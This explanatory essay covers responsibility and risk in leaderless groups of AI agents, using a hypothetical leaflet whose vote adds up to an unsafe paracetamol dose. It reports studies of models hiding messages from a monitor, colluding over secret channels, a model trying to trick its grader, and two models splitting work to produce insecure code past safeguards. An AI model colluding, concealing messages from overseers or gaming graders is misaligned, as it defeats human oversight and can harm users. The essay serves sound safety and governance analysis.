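| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| Mixed subjects, after practice on similar questions | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% |
| Advanced science questions (RBench-T) | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% |
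| SMFR | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% |

An intermediate setting did best in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the puzzles, where the agents had practised on similar questions beforehand. But the gains may come from dividing the problem into parts, which neither extreme did before handing it over. The best setting sent every part to the decentralised group on the first MMLU-Pro test, and almost every part to the led group on SMFR. A designer could therefore use a coordinator once, to divide the work, and then decide separately whether the agents doing it need a leader.

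## Who answers for a decision that no single model made?

The organisation that sets up a leaderless group of models usually has to answer for the group's decisions, because it chose the members and the rule that combines their votes. No model can be held responsible instead, since the law does not treat AI systems as persons. Responsibility is much less clear when agents from several companies meet on a shared platform and nobody set up the group as a whole.

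### A leaflet that no model wanted

Suppose a pharmacy chain publishes advice leaflets that three models from different companies write together. A program from a fourth company counts the models' votes on every paragraph and includes each one that wins a majority. For a leaflet about flu, the models vote on three paragraphs, each recommending a product with 2 grams of paracetamol in a day's doses. An adult should take at most 4 grams a day.

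| Paragraph | Model A | Model B | Model C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets, 2 g a day | Yes | Yes | No | Included |
| Hot drinks, 2 g a day | Yes | No | Yes | Included |
| Capsules, 2 g a day | No | Yes | Yes | Included |
| Total paracetamol | 4 g | 4 g | 4 g | 6 g |

The leaflet recommends 6 grams a day, which could damage a reader's liver, although every model voted for a safe total. As with the bridge notice, the group's result matches no model's position. Model A can explain why it voted for tablets and drinks, but no model can explain why the leaflet recommends all three products.

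It is also unclear which model to correct. Changing any one of the six "yes" votes would have made the leaflet safe, so all three models contributed equally, and none gave dangerous advice on its own. If the models instead share an error and all approve the whole leaflet, one company can't solve the problem by fixing its own model, because the other two still outvote it.

Responsibility is also spread across the companies. Each developer can say that its model stayed within the limit, the fourth company can show that its program counted correctly, and the pharmacy can say that it relied on three reputable models. Legal scholars call this a problem of "many hands". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes a related "responsibility gap" for crimes by AI agents, which arises because the agent lacks legal personhood and neither its developer nor its user can predict what it will do.

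The pharmacy bears more responsibility than the excuses suggest, because it chose to count votes paragraph by paragraph and to publish leaflets that nobody had read, and could have done otherwise. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves, within a formal model, that once agents are autonomous enough, there may be nobody with both enough influence over an outcome and enough knowledge of it to bear meaningful responsibility. But the law can make someone pay without requiring that knowledge, as it already does for many defective products.

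How easy it is to find who is responsible depends on the rules the agents share. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. One organisation may govern every agent, as the pharmacy does even though it rents its models. Several organisations may bring their agents into a marketplace with agreed terms. Or agents may meet on the open internet, where no authority covers them all.

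### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The leaflet is only one example of how a group can go wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. The leaflet is an example, since all three models shared the goal of giving safe advice. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, one model had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either rule works if everyone follows it, so testing each model alone would have found nothing wrong.

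Conflict means that agents with different goals end up with one outcome when another would have made at least one of them better off and none worse off. The three models would be in conflict if they served rival drug makers and blocked one another's products until the leaflet was empty. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a test in which 15 language models had to share fisheries, pastures or limits on pollution. Even the best models avoided ruining the shared resource only 54% of the time.

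Collusion between people is usually secret and at someone else's expense. Hammond and colleagues define it more broadly for AI, as cooperation that people do not want, because it may be hard to say that a program intended anything, and existing law may not forbid what it did. For example, models A and B would be colluding if they secretly agreed to each vote for products that the other's developer had a stake in.

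### Can models collude without a meeting?

The best-known evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% across all markets with competition. Reid and colleagues put the increase at about 36% in markets with two or three sellers. The algorithms were not language models and could not communicate directly. They probably learned from the market that undercutting a rival didn't pay, which economists call tacit collusion.

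Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model had to pass a secret to another while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and GPT-2 not at all. The researchers told the models to hide the message, so the figures measure ability, not whether models would do this unprompted. These models are several generations old, and the trend suggests that newer ones would do better.

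*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tests how inclined agents are to collude. The agents play either a bluffing game called Liar's Bar or a game called Cleanup, in which they compete for resources but must also maintain the environment that produces them. The experimenters offer some agents a secret channel or a secret hint, which they can refuse. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which language models fixed prices, divided up markets and coordinated as sellers in auctions.

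Collusion is especially hard to recognise in a group whose purpose is to agree. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion in simulated markets, lists the "boundary problem" of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation as an open difficulty. If two models always vote alike, they may both be right, share blind spots, follow the majority or be colluding, and their voting record would look the same in all four cases.

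Reid and colleagues suggest reading the agents' written reasoning and testing whether an agent behaves differently when told nobody is monitoring it. They warn against training agents to avoid whatever the monitor detects, because that could teach them to collude in less visible ways. They also note that the organisation running a colluding agent usually profits from the collusion, so a marketplace can't rely on its members to look for it voluntarily.

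### Would the proposed safeguards have stopped the leaflet?

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose safeguards for markets where large numbers of AI agents work and trade. They expect no single safeguard to be enough and acknowledge that many are not fully developed. The leaflet is much simpler than such a market, but it gives an idea of what each safeguard can do.

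The first is a record of who contributed what. Tomašev and colleagues want a log that agents can add to but not alter. Each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, so if someone changed an old entry, it would no longer match the code in the next one. With the votes on record, an investigator could quickly reconstruct the table above and see that the fault lay in voting on each paragraph separately. But the log would not show who should have noticed this beforehand.

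Records are harder to assemble when organisations keep their own. Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log in which each organisation signs the entries for its own agents. As with the generals' signed messages, a signature shows who vouched for an entry but doesn't prove that the entry is true. Reid and colleagues also suggest recording how an agent interpreted each message, since two agents can read the same words differently.

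Agent identities would have made little difference to the pharmacy, which already knew whose models it was using. They matter more on an open platform, where one owner could enter four agents under different names and outvote three honest ones. Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable identifier tied to its legal owner. These identifiers would expose the four agents' common owner, but unless they also recorded each agent's model, they would not reveal that agents with different owners run on the same model and are likely to make the same mistakes.

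Tomašev and colleagues would also limit who may join. Agents would have to meet standards for resisting attacks and stopping on command, and would pay a deposit before taking on high-stakes work. All three leaflet models could have met such standards, and none would have lost its deposit, because each model's choices were safe individually. Entry tests can also miss deliberate misuse. Hammond and colleagues describe an attempt to produce code with security flaws by splitting the work between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them. Each model succeeded less than 3% of the time alone, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. The models therefore need to be tested as a group, ideally again whenever a developer updates one of them.

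A rule for the whole group would have been the most direct remedy. No agent checked the final leaflet against the pharmacy's overall task, which is one of the risk factors that Reid and colleagues list. The pharmacy could have asked the models to vote again on the finished leaflet, or had a program add up the doses. The program would be more reliable for doses, but only a final vote could catch a danger that nobody had thought of, and then only if most of the models noticed it. For work that a simple program can't check, Tomašev and colleagues suggest an AI judge that decides whether the result meets the agreed conditions. A group with such a judge is no longer leaderless, since the judge can reject what the members have agreed.

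The last safeguard is a person with the power to halt the group. Tomašev and colleagues call for trained overseers, supported by "circuit breakers" that automatically slow or stop agents when their activity looks dangerous. A stop command has to reach every agent, including any that members have started elsewhere. In the pharmacy's case, nine ordinary votes would not have tripped a circuit breaker, and an overseer could have withdrawn the leaflet only after someone spotted the error. A pharmacist who read every leaflet before publication would have been much more likely to prevent the harm.

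That works for ten leaflets a week, but with thousands a day the pharmacist would end up approving text unread. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a position like this, where a person is blamed for failures they could not have prevented. A designer can reduce the load by sending only high-stakes leaflets for review. Reid and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before an agent's commitments take effect, so people have time to intervene.

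### Where EU law looks for one responsible party

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. Broadly, a provider develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses it. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover agents, so agents are not a separate category. The document describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

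The Act places its most detailed requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used to hire people or decide who gets essential services. Under amendments made in 2026, these requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses like hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary, the draft treats several systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. This includes agents that coordinate their actions, and it prevents companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts. If three companies' models voted on job applicants, for example, the companies could not avoid the rules by arguing that each model only cast a vote.

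Under the Act, a single system needs a provider. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* makes a company the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that combined three general-purpose models into a hiring panel would probably be the panel's provider. The models' developers would have to agree in writing what information, technical access and help they will give the employer. If someone else has turned a company's system into a high-risk one, the company must also share its documentation and known failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that the system was not for such use.

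This is a sensible arrangement when one organisation has assembled the group. It does not cover the leaflet, which is probably not high-risk, so an injured reader would have to rely on liability law. Hammond and colleagues explain that liability often requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care. If several parties are liable, joint and several liability lets the victim claim the full amount from any one of them, without working out each party's share. But it doesn't help if none of them was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may help more, because it makes companies strictly liable for defective AI systems, whether or not they were careless. *AI Agents Under EU Law* gives its starting date as late 2026. The victim would still need to show which product was defective, and the best candidate may be the combined system rather than any of the models.

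Rules for the developers also apply to each company separately. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires providers to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. All three developers could fill these roles without anyone being responsible for how their models vote together.

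The law is hardest to apply to a group that nobody assembled. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) follows the Act in defining this as the use that the provider intends. If agents from three companies find one another online and start making decisions together, no provider has intended a use for the group. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify who counts as the provider in such cases. The current draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

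Several critics think the problem is assigning duties by role at all. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that this approach fails because nobody has a complete view of the risks, and that companies supplying tools to agents often fall outside the Act's main categories. Article 25 does cover suppliers of tools for high-risk systems, but only through their contracts with the provider, and it exempts most free and open-source tools. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, likewise finds that real supply chains are far more complex than the roles in the Act. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the rules on reporting accidents.

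### Many checkers or a named authority?

Some researchers see groups of models as a safety measure. Tomašev and colleagues argue that many agents may be easier to govern than one very powerful model, because regulators can observe and restrict what passes between agents, whereas a model's internal reasoning is opaque. Models in a group can also block one another's harmful output, as in consensus sampling. Hammond and colleagues add that groups could be more robust and spread the benefits of AI more widely.

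These advantages depend on the members checking one another honestly and communicating in ways that people can read. People can't read hidden messages, and shared errors weaken the checks even when every member is honest. A model may also try to manipulate its checker. Hammond and colleagues trained a small, older model, Llama 2 7B, on documents that described how to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. Nobody asked it to cheat, but it tried to trick the grader in 4% of cases when told that the grader was another model, and never when told that the grader was human.

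The case for a named authority starts from how human organisations assign responsibility when many people contribute to a decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* points out that the chain of command determines who is ultimately responsible, and that groups of agents have no equivalent. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent, much as managers answer for their staff. That party has to be a person or an organisation, because a coordinator agent would have nominal authority but little insight into the other agents' reasoning, and it could not pay compensation or appear in court.

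That organisation does not have to work out which model was to blame. Tomašev and colleagues point out that company law often holds a firm liable as a single entity, without dividing the fault among its employees, and suggest similar arrangements for groups of agents. Insurance could pay the compensation. An injured reader could then be compensated even though all three models had voted for a safe dose.

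Tomašev and colleagues warn that if a central authority enforces the rules, powerful people or the agents themselves might capture its enforcement systems and then disable them or use them as a weapon. This is a serious objection to putting one authority over a whole economy of agents, but a much weaker one to having a pharmacy manager oversee leaflets.

The two positions are compatible for a group like the pharmacy's. The models can remain peers that check one another, while a named manager is responsible for the voting rule, decides which models may take part and withdraws bad leaflets. The clerk who set up the notice about the water shut-off had much the same power over the result, so holding a designer responsible doesn't give the group a new leader.

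On the open internet, no such manager exists. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat unknown agents there as untrusted and to verify every interaction. An organisation can also refuse to be bound by a group's decision until a member of its staff approves it. This makes decisions somewhat slower, but it leaves someone to answer for the consequences.
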